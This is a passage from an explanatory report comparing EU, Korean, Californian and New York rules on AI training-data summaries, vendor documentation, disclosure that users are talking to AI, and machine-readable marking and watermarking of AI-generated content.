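Open-source providers still have to publish a summary of what they trained the model on, using a mandatory template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must publish it on their website and wherever else they distribute the model when the model goes on the EU market. If further training on new data changes the summary's content, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

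The summary is mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data may be in the training set. It can also help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse the data was and take steps against discrimination, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) notes.

How much a provider must reveal depends on the source of the data:

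- It must list large public datasets by name.
- For scraped websites, it must name the crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- For licensed data it needs to say little, because the rights holders already know about the deal.
- It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
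- It must state whether it used data from its own users, and which models on the market produced any synthetic data.

Readers see only very broad size ranges for text, images and other types of data, not the exact mix. The maker of the retailer's bot might find Polish news sites among the domains but couldn't tell whether Polish made up 0.1% of the text or 5%.

Early practice was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found, using 242 questions on matters such as clarity and completeness. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency, while a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 percent. The Phi-4 document answered the template's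 question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it omitted the section on user data.

The Phi-4 result deserves some caution because Microsoft never labelled the document as its official summary. The researchers also chose the weights for each question and counted optional fields as mandatory. A good grade means that a provider filled in the form well, but it doesn't prove that the answers are true, and outsiders can't check them against the training data.

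Many more summaries had appeared by the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, found faults in the newer ones too in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Google had issued a single document for a whole family of models, though it had trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often differed in important ways.

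### Korea, California and New York

Korea's AI Basic Act barely specifies which company in the supply chain owes which duty, as Eichen observes. Shin & Kim's account of the Act and its decree lists no document that a developer must give to a business that builds a service on its AI. Both companies are AI business operators, so the duties for high-impact AI can apply to each of them. Under these duties, they must plan for risks, explanations and user protection, put people in charge of supervising the AI, and keep records of these measures for five years. They must also post the main points of their plans and the supervisors' contact details on a website or at their premises, but they may leave out trade secrets.

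A service operator can therefore read what its developer has posted, like anyone else, but that may not be enough. The operator needs to plan how it will explain the AI's results and the main criteria behind them, which it can hardly do for a model that another company built. The ministry can use its guidelines to urge developers to cooperate, but the operator cannot enforce them. Because the operator's own duties are still binding, it should secure the developer's help in the contract. Shin & Kim recommend standard contract templates for dealings with outside AI suppliers.

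Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, business customers get only the information that developers publish for everyone. For a company in Los Angeles that builds on a frontier model, this includes a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If the developer also sells the model in Europe, the company can read the public EU summary of training content. The company gets information about its own product or customers only if it can negotiate for it.

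### The EU database

Under Article 49 of the AI Act, providers must register systems with Annex III uses in an EU database before putting them on the market. Most of the database will be public. A full entry describes the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, and for most systems includes the instructions for use. A bank will be able to read the instructions for several credit-scoring tools before it talks to any vendor. Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure are registered in national registers. Private deployers such as banks don't have to register their use of a system, but public authorities do.

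Providers that consider their Annex III system not to be high-risk must also register it, in a shorter form. The Omnibus shortened this form further by removing the list of countries where the system is available and the summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. The entry still gives the provider, the system, its purpose and the exception that the provider relies on. For a CV tool, the provider might claim that it performs only "a narrow procedural task".

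Customers have reason to check the register, because a provider that uses an exception to the high-risk rules doesn't have to supply Article 13 instructions. A credit-scoring tool registered in the shorter form would be suspicious, because systems that profile people can't use an exception. The Omnibus did not postpone the registration duty in Article 49, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so there is little to register before December 2027.

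### What the bank needs from its vendor

Suppose the Madrid bank buys a new credit-scoring tool in 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply, and also uses it in Seoul. The bank needs facts from the vendor to choose the tool, supervise it and tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

| What the bank needs to know | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | Sign of a deficient document |
|---|---|---|---|
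| Which loans and borrowers the tool is for | In the instructions | No specific duty | A purpose as vague as "financial decisions" |
| How often it is wrong | In the instructions, with the metric | No specific duty | A percentage with no metric |
| How it performs for particular groups | In the instructions, "when appropriate" | No specific duty | An overall figure only, with no reason given |
| What lies behind a score | In the instructions, "where applicable" | Main points of the vendor's explanation plan, posted publicly | The same list of factors for every applicant |
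| When staff should overrule it | Oversight measures in the instructions | Contact details of the vendor's supervisors, posted publicly | "A human should review the result" |
| How to reconstruct an old decision | Guidance on logs, where relevant | Vendor keeps records of its safety measures, but need not hand them over | Logs that omit the version of the tool |

The California and New York laws do not require the specialist vendor to disclose any of these facts, because it does not train a frontier model. Even if the vendor built its tool on a frontier model, the lab's transparency report would not show how well the tool predicts defaults.

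If 5 percent of borrowers default, a tool that approves everyone is right in 95 percent of cases. A bank therefore can't judge a tool from the claim that it is "95 percent accurate", even if the figure is true. The bank also needs to know how many defaulters the tool catches and how many reliable borrowers it turns away.

Overall figures can also hide a group that the tool serves badly. Imagine a test on 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 have recently moved to Spain. The tool is wrong about 4 percent of the settled applicants and 22 percent of the newcomers:

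(9,000 × 0.04) + (1,000 × 0.22) = 360 + 220 = 580 errors

That is an overall error rate of 5.8 percent, which looks respectable. If the bank had only that number, it would not know that the error rate for newcomers is more than five times the rate for everyone else.

A vendor's instructions are worth checking for the faults found in the training summaries. The vendor may promise to obey the law where it should give a fact, or use one document for several versions that behave differently. Blankvoort and colleagues also marked down a Polish model's summary for referring readers to outside papers instead of giving the details.

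If the vendor won't supply the missing information, the bank can run the tool on past loans and compare its scores with which borrowers repaid. This is a good check on the vendor's figures, but it can't cover rejected applicants, because the bank never found out whether they would have repaid.

### Trade secrets and volume

Suppliers can object that the most informative details are trade secrets, and customers that they will drown in the rest.

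The objection that disclosure would reveal trade secrets is fairly weak for high-risk systems. Article 13 of the EU AI Act has no exception for trade secrets, and it mostly requires information about how a system behaves rather than how the provider built it. A vendor can disclose its tool's error rate for self-employed applicants without revealing the model's parameters. Explaining individual scores is riskier, because enough explanations might help a competitor copy the tool or help applicants game it.

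The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, because Article 53 expressly protects trade secrets and, under the code's form, downstream providers do not receive details of the measures against bias. The Commission replies that authorities can obtain these details in confidence. That gives the Berlin start-up some protection, but only if an authority requests the details, so the start-up still has to test the model for bias itself.

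Instructions that are both "concise" and "complete" will be hard to write. The code's form addresses this with suggested lengths, such as 20 words on a model's architecture and 200 on its intended uses. Its fixed fields also let readers find a specific answer quickly and notice when it is blank. The template for training summaries leaves more room for free description, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that this made the summaries harder to compare.

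Unlike a bank, a two-person firm choosing a model has no lawyers or analysts to read such material, and may not read it at all. It can instead consult the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the published summaries from A+ to F and lists the models that still lack one.

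## Telling people that AI is being used

Shoppers who chat with the Berlin start-up's bot mostly need to know that no human is answering. The EU AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act require companies to tell them, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't. Separate duties apply to the images, audio and text that an AI system produces.

### The provider's duty in the EU

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. The start-up therefore can't leave the notice to the online shops that use its bot. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the start-up remains responsible for the notice throughout the product's life, whichever business deploys it. The start-up should lock the notice on, because some shops would switch it off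 if they could.

An interaction is a two-way exchange. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI can start it, as when a bot messages a customer about a late parcel and then responds to the reply. The Commission does not count the use of spam filters, recommender systems or automated translation as an interaction.

The duty doesn't apply when a person uses AI behind the scenes. If a call-centre worker properly reviews an AI draft before sending it, the customer is dealing with the worker. But it isn't enough that a human could step in. A shop whose staff approve hundreds of drafts an hour without reading them should assume that customers need the notice.

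### Which notices fail

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it must be clear, easy to tell apart from other information, and accessible to people with disabilities where EU accessibility law requires this. If children are likely to use the system, they must be able to understand the notice too. The European Commission considers each of these insufficient on its own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or the product's documentation
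- a watermark or metadata that people can't perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)
- a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call

Someone could see any of these and still not know whether a person or an AI is writing the messages. For example, a shop could truthfully say "Services on this website use AI" if it used AI to recommend shoes but had human staff answer questions.

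A line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of a chat is usually enough. A phone system has to give the notice aloud. The law firm CMS advises repeating it during longer calls to an AI hotline.

The Commission expects systems to remind users that they are dealing with AI in riskier situations. These include conversations with children or elderly people, advice on money, law or health, complaint handling, and AI companions to which users may become attached. An ordinary customer-service bot that handles complaints may therefore need to do more than identify itself as AI in its greeting. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

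The guidelines set no interval for reminders, and the Commission accepts that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. A bot that only tracks parcels can reasonably give fewer reminders than one that handles disputed refunds.

### AI agents

AI agents handle tasks such as bookings, correspondence and purchases, and many of the people they contact never chose to use AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. An agent phoning a restaurant could open with "I'm an AI system calling for Anna Keller".

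A provider often can't predict whom its agent will contact. In that case, it must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a human, including someone who represents a company. For example, an agent that emails a hotel's general address should include the notice because a receptionist may read the message. Exchanges purely between machines need no notice if the output isn't meant to reach a person.

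The agent must also remind the person who gives it instructions that it is AI, both at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising an action or reporting the result.

The duty to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission says the duty is needed to show who authorized the agent and who is accountable for what it does. That is a good reason when the agent signs a contract, but a weaker one when it only asks for a price, since a human caller could do that anonymously. A provider could argue in court that the guidelines overreach here, but leaving the name out is risky because the guidelines influence fines.

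A restaurant also has no easy way to check whether an agent represents Ms Keller. The Commission suggests verifiable credentials, such as electronic attestations stored in the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, but asks for these only "to the extent feasible".

### When the AI is obvious

Under the EU AI Act, providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The standard resembles the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. The provider works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers what an average member of that group would recognise. The European Commission limits the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. Most people know that chatbots exist, but they may not recognise one when they use it.

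A coding assistant is exempt if it is available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human. A company that sells the same assistant to the general public can't easily rely on this exemption, because students and hobbyists will also use it. The exemption also wouldn't cover a coding agent that posts comments on other people's software projects, since those people may mistake it for a human contributor.

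A robot pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal needs a notice, even though its owner, who charges its battery, knows it is a robot. The provider must also consider other people who may encounter it, such as a care-home resident with dementia who may believe a robot cat is alive. The guidelines don't explain how to notify that resident. A spoken message or a label on the collar might help, but neither is certain to.

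A public helpdesk chatbot needs a notice because customers may think a human is replying. The same software may not need one as an internal helpdesk assistant if the staff have had proper training and know that they are using AI.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the Act most strictly for systems open to the general public. They rule out the exception where the users include vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI. The Act refers to a well-informed and observant person, so a provider could object that the Commission has replaced this standard with that of the most easily confused user. The Commission's examples don't settle whether it has, because it also exempts AI in household appliances and some computer-controlled characters in single-player games, which children use too. Providers of most chatbots have little reason to dispute the point, since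 a one-line notice is easy to add.

Even where the exception applies, consumer law may require the seller of an AI coaching or companion service to tell customers, before they sign up, that the service uses AI.

A separate exception covers AI that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI agent used undercover in an online investigation. The exception doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes burglary reports must tell people that it is AI.

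### Notices that EU deployers must give

The EU AI Act makes deployers responsible for three further notices. Employers and banks will not have to give two of them until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

| Notice | Who gives it | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with AI, Article 50(1) | Provider | Anyone interacting directly with the system | 2 August 2026 |
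| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI at work, Article 26(7) | Employer | Affected workers and their representatives | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| High-risk AI in decisions about people, Article 26(11) | Deployer | The people concerned | 2 December 2027 |

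An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, so a tool that looks for anger in the wording of an email doesn't count. A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to sort people into groups, for example by age. The definition excludes features that are only an accessory to another commercial service and are strictly necessary for technical reasons.

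CMS gives two examples. A shop that estimates customers' ages from their faces needs a notice at the entrance, and a phone line that analyses callers' moods to route their calls must inform the callers. The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings later. A company that plans to do this should tell callers during the call, when it can still reach them easily.

Article 50(3) only requires the deployer to disclose that the system is operating. Data protection law also requires the deployer to explain why it processes the data, and the European Commission allows companies to put both disclosures in one notice. Police and other authorities don't have to give the Article 50(3) notice when the law permits them to use such systems against crime, subject to safeguards.

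Telling people about an AI system doesn't make it lawful. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so whoever runs the phone line generally couldn't analyse their own staff's moods even if they told them. The Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but until December 2027 callers are entitled to the notice and not to the safeguards for high-risk systems.

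Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The notice must say that workers will be subject to the system, but the text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, lists no other required content. Workers may never receive this notice for software installed before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. But employers may already have to tell them under other laws. *Recital 92*, a page of the online edition of the Act by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, confirms that existing EU and national duties to inform and consult workers about the use of AI remain in place.

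Article 26(11) covers Annex III systems that make decisions about people or help to make them. The Madrid bank will have to tell loan applicants about its credit-scoring tool even if an employee takes the final decision. The notice doesn't have to give reasons for the decision, since the right to reasons is separate.

The rules on clarity and timing in Article 50 don't extend to these two notices, and Article 26(11) sets no time or form for notice. A bank might try to put the notice in the small print of its loan application. The applicant could fairly argue that a notice people are unlikely to read doesn't "inform" them, but the text doesn't settle the point. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could settle it.

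### Korea's advance notice

Article 31(1) of Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI business operators to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. According to Shin & Kim's summary of the ministry's transparency guidelines, this duty falls on the operator that delivers the service to end users. The San Francisco lab must therefore give notice for its own chatbot, but not for every service that other companies build on its model.

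When a Korean shop puts a start-up's bot on its website, it can be hard to tell which company is delivering the service to customers. The two should agree in their contract which of them will notify customers that AI is being used.

Operators can give the notice in any of these ways:

- in the terms of use, a contract, the sign-up process or a user manual
- on the screen while providing the service
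- on a sign at the place where they offer an offline service, where people can see it before use

Under Korea's act, an operator does not have to notify users if the use of AI is already apparent. According to Shin & Kim, the product's name can make it apparent, as can text on the screen, the product's exterior or the output. An app called "AI Tutor" might therefore need no further notice in Korea. In the EU, its provider would still have to show that the name leaves users, including children, in almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI.

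The second exception covers AI that an operator uses solely for its own internal business. For example, a company doesn't have to notify staff who use its AI to summarise meetings. An employer that has built a tool to assess its workers might also try to rely on this exception, whereas Article 26(7) will require an EU employer to tell workers about such a tool.

Operators in Korea owe the notice only to users. If a vendor sells a hiring tool to an employer, "user" most naturally means the employer, which already knows that it bought AI. Job applicants are "affected persons", and Article 31(1) doesn't clearly entitle them to notice. Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act will entitle applicants in the EU to notice, but only from December 2027.

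### Whether the terms of service are enough

The biggest difference between the two laws is that an operator in Korea can give its advance notice in the terms of service, while a provider in the EU can't rely on the terms alone. The European Commission reasons that users often don't read them. A Korean customer could accept the terms and use the service months later without remembering the notice.

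The difference matters less for chatbots than it first appears, because Korea also requires operators to label generated output. Under the ministry's guidelines, chat services can do this with an opening notice or a permanent logo in the chat window, according to Shin & Kim. An operator that mentions AI only in its terms would meet the advance-notice duty but might still break the labelling duty.

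The difference matters more in practice for high-impact AI that generates no content, such as software that scores loan applications. The operator has no output to label as AI-generated, so a contract clause may be the only notice the customer gets.

### California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prohibits a chatbot from posing as a human, but other laws in both states cover some cases. California's 2018 bot law prohibits the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to deceive people into a purchase or to influence their vote. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a notice that the companion is AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. New York's AI companion law requires such a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

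Both companion laws exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service. The start-up's bot could therefore answer a New Yorker's question about shoe sizes without disclosing that it is AI.

### One chatbot notice for the EU and Korea

The start-up could use this notice in both places:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. Generative AI writes the answers.

It should appear in the chat window before the customer can type anything, with a permanent "AI" label beside the bot's name.

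| Element | EU, Article 50(1) | Korea, Article 31(1) |
|---|---|---|
| "You are chatting with an AI system" | Required: identifies this conversation as AI | Useful, but doesn't name the type of AI |
| "not a person" | Optional: makes the point plain to children and inexperienced users | Optional |
| "Generative AI writes the answers" | Optional, and too technical to be enough alone | Required: names the type of AI |
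| In the chat window, before the first message | Required by the first interaction, where people won't overlook it | Counts as advance notice; the terms of use would also do |
| Permanent "AI" label | Recommended in some contexts, and useful in long chats | Optional |

The start-up needs to translate the notice for each market and make sure screen readers can read it. In Korea, the notice also serves as the label for answers inside the chat window, but not for text that customers download.

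The start-up must also make sure that the bot answers truthfully if a customer later asks whether they are talking to a human. Shops often give a bot a name and a personality, so the start-up should make sure that no instruction from a shop can make it claim to be human. When a customer starts a complaint, the bot should repeat the notice.

A bot that interviews job applicants needs two more sentences: "Your answers help decide whether we offer you a job. Korean law classes this as high-impact AI." The first gives the notice required by Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission allows companies to combine with the notice under Article 50(1). The second is needed only in Korea. In the EU, the bot's provider must make sure applicants are told they are talking to an AI, and the employer must tell them it is used in the hiring decision, so the provider should leave space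 in the opening message for the employer's text.

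## Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it

If a customer copies a chatbot's answer into an email or posts an AI-made picture elsewhere, the next person doesn't see the notice that appeared in the chat window. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act therefore requires providers to mark the content itself with a signal that software can detect. Korea's AI Basic Act allows such a signal as one option. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require marking, but a separate California law covers it.

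### What Article 50(2) requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission treats marking and detectability as two linked duties, so a provider that adds a watermark but gives people no way to check for it fulfils only one. Content that mixes human and AI work must also be marked, and a video with sound needs marks in both the pictures and the soundtrack.

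The Berlin start-up, as the provider of its bot, is responsible for marking the bot's answers, even though the San Francisco lab's model generates them. The start-up can rely on a watermark that the lab adds, but it must be able to show that the watermark meets the Act's standard.

That standard has four parts, which providers must meet "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission's guidelines explain them as follows:

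- Effective: the provider can detect its marks, and people can use them to tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate in normal conditions, across the whole range of content the system produces.
- Robust: detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: marks and detectors from different providers work together, whichever techniques they use.

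Feasibility doesn't depend on the individual provider's resources, so a shortage of engineers doesn't excuse a small company. The company can still cite the cost of a method and the limits of the type of content. No provider has to use a technique that is still experimental.

### Content that needs no mark

The Commission's guidelines leave out a good deal of AI output:

- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it
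- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and button labels
- messages between machines that no person sees, and an AI agent's intermediate reasoning
- playlists and other selections of existing content
- sensor readings and recordings that AI has not altered
- intermediate material in a closed production process, such as a film studio's, although the final output needs a mark
- strictly technical material that only a limited group of professionals at the provider and deployer will see, with safeguards against misuse
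- live content that nobody records, for example in a video game, if marking isn't feasible and players know that AI is generating it

The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include grammar correction, translation, transcription, minor cropping and blurring faces. Providers must mark summaries, face swaps, cloned voices and paraphrases that change a text's style and meaning. If a writing tool both corrects commas and writes summaries, its provider only has to mark the summaries.

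Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with the underlying test, which is whether the edit changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Deleting a background is exempt, for example, but if the background is a protest march, deleting it changes what the photo shows, so a careful provider would mark the result. AI that the law authorises for fighting crime is also exempt.

### Signed metadata

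Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its picture, sound or text. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In outline, signing works like this:

1. The generator writes a short statement that AI made the file.
2. It adds a hash, a number computed from the content that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. The provider signs the statement with a secret key.
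4. A checking tool uses the provider's public certificate to confirm the signature, then recomputes the hash to see whether the content is still the same.

Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key, so false alarms are very unlikely. But the statement is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove the statement. A sentence pasted into an email cannot carry it.

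### Invisible watermarks in images and audio

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. For images, developers commonly train two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to many pixels, and the other learns to recognise them. During training, the developer crops, blurs and compresses the images before the second network processes them, so the networks learn a pattern that survives these edits. Audio watermarks similarly use changes to the sound that listeners don't notice.

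A good image watermark can survive a screenshot. But its detector returns only a probability, whereas a metadata signature is either valid or invalid. A determined person may also be able to destroy the watermark by adding noise or having another AI model redraw the picture. Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use both.

### Statistical watermarks in text

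Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, explains the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. (Strictly, models choose tokens and not whole words, but the principle is the same.)

1. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding few words to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
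2. It makes green words more likely. Red words remain possible, so the model can still use one when nothing else fits.
3. A detector with the same key recreates the lists for each position and counts the green words.

If the lists are equal in size, about half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count is above half, in units of the normal random variation. For T words, of which G are green, this z-score is:

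z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Puccetti gives an unmarked passage about turtles with 51 green words out of 91, and a watermarked one with 72 out of 100:

Unmarked: (51 − 45.5) ÷ 4.77 = 1.15

Watermarked: (72 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4.4

The detector in this example reports a watermark only if the score exceeds 4, so it flags the second passage and not the first. Only about one in 185,000 unmarked texts would score 4.4 or more.

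Under the same formula, short texts are harder to detect. If 18 out of 25 words are green, the proportion is again 72 percent, but the score is only (18 − 12.5) ÷ 2.5 = 2.2, which is too low for the detector to flag the text.

Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than the same number of edits in one block. Suppose someone replaces 25 randomly chosen words in the 100-word watermarked passage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend computing each list from a window of four words. If those are the four preceding words, a word keeps its signal only when it and all four are unchanged, which is true of about 24 percent of the words (0.75 to the fifth power). The surplus of 22 green words shrinks to about 5, and the z-score falls to roughly 1. If the editor instead rewrites the last 25 words, the score falls only to about 3.3, and a longer text edited in the same way would stay above 4.

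Google's SynthID chooses each word through a small tournament, which gives its detector more evidence per word. In Puccetti's example, the model draws eight candidates from its usual probabilities. SynthID uses one secret list to narrow them to four, a second to narrow those to two, and a third to pick the winner. The detector then checks the chosen words against all three lists.

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). When "overcast" and "grey" would both suit a sentence about the weather, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one is used, instead of an ordinary random number. When only one word is right, such as the answer to 2 + 2, the watermark cannot affect the choice, so facts, mathematics and code carry a weaker signal than an essay.

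Experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Google tested this claim by watermarking part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Logging and fingerprinting

A provider can also record what its system produces, storing either the output itself (logging) or a fingerprint, a compact summary that lets it recognise copies. To check a picture, the provider computes the picture's fingerprint and looks for a match in its records.

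Logging outputs adds nothing to the content, so there is nothing to strip out. But the provider has to store a record for every output, and outsiders depend on those records. Logs can also reveal what people asked for. The Commission says that providers shouldn't process information about who created the content in order to mark or detect it.

Neither logs nor ordinary text watermarks work well for open models that people run on their own computers. The original developer never sees the output, so cannot log it, and users can delete the code that favours green words. Developers could try to train the pattern into the model's weights, but users can retrain those too.

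### What the code of practice asks for

Puccetti found that no single method meets all of the EU AI Act's requirements. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content therefore asks providers to combine methods. The table is based on a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

| Output | Marks under the code |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | At least two, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark |
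| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more, such as a long chat answer | One, because the text can't carry metadata |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) | No watermark needed |
| Output that can't leave a closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system | One |

Another law firm, Freshfields, adds that the provider must time-stamp the metadata as well as sign it. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria. Logging and fingerprinting are optional. Signatories must also, as far as feasible, keep existing metadata in files that users upload, and their terms must forbid users to remove it.

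Most answers from the Berlin start-up's shopping bot are probably shorter than the 200-token limit, so they would need no watermark. The same goes for fake product reviews and most social media posts, which are among the most likely places for AI text to deceive people. The limit reflects what detectors can do today and, according to the code, may come down as they improve. Article 50(2) contains no such limit, so a provider that hasn't signed the code would have to argue that marking such short texts isn't feasible.

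The code also requires signatories to offer a detector, normally free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for high-volume requests if detection costs them a lot. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access. Paul, Weiss says the duty to offer a detector goes beyond the express terms of Article 50(2), while the Commission derives it from the Act's requirement that content be "detectable". If the Commission's reading is right, companies that haven't signed the code need a detector too.

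Under the code, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each one in turn. They could use a shared system that sends each query to the right detector, or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. The Act itself doesn't set this deadline.

The code had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include Midjourney, Stability AI or ElevenLabs, which make well-known image and voice generators. These companies still have to mark their output if they offer their systems in the EU.

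### Korea's machine-readable option

Korea requires operators to label the output of generative AI. For ordinary output, its Enforcement Decree lets them use either a label that people can perceive or a mark that only software can read. An operator that chooses the machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the output. A machine-readable mark isn't enough for realistic deepfakes.

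An operator in Korea can therefore put a visible caption on a picture and leave the file unmarked, which wouldn't satisfy Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. The decree also has no counterpart to the EU's four quality requirements. Korea's one-time notice to the user does go further than the EU rule, which lets a provider mark a picture without telling the user anything. Neither rule gives much help to someone who receives the picture later, because the notice goes to the user and the mark helps only a recipient who has a tool that can read it.

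A company active in both the EU and Korea can use its EU mark in Korea too and add a line such as "AI generated this file" beside the download button.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's marking rules are in a separate law, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942). It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden information about origin in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, as the think tank CEPA points out. The hidden information includes the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time of creation, which is more than Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. It also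 requires large online platforms to detect such information and make it available to users from 2027.

### What developers had done by December 2026

Before the law required marking, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, checked 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 19 (38 percent). An outside audit can miss a private watermark that only the provider can detect, so the true figure may have been somewhat higher. The audit covered only image generators, so it is weak evidence about text, which is harder to mark.

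The large developers have settled on similar methods for marking images. OpenAI and Meta both combine C2PA metadata with invisible watermarks, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). OpenAI began adding the metadata to images from DALL-E 3 in 2024. Anyone can use OpenAI's tools to check images and audio.

Text watermarking came later. Google was already using SynthID in Gemini when Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic extended this to older models during the transition period, and by early December all 19 models on its list had text watermarks. In six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, so a company that builds on one of them can't assume that its output carries a usable mark.

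OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes a rollout to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface have to turn on the watermark themselves. A start-up in Berlin could easily miss this step and break the law, even though the model it uses can mark its text.

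Claude's watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit it by region. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so a post that an American writes with ChatGPT can reach European readers without one.

In OpenAI's own tests of a text watermark, a detector set to flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked passages found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent.

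Academic results can look much better. Puccetti cites a 2023 study by Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose method could detect a watermark in as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits to up to half of them. But they also found that detection depends heavily on how much the model's word choice can vary. OpenAI's figures are probably a better guide to what happens when people edit a chatbot's answers, because they come from a watermark designed for a commercial product.

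### Marks on text that people wrote

Critics also complain that Claude's watermark covers too much. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) objects that it flags text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could add an AI signature to them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

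The watermark can only be in words that Claude chooses, so proofreading that corrects a few commas is unlikely to trigger a detector. When Claude translates a text, however, it chooses every word. A detector could therefore flag an essay that a Polish author wrote alone and had Claude translate into English, even though the Commission exempts translations.

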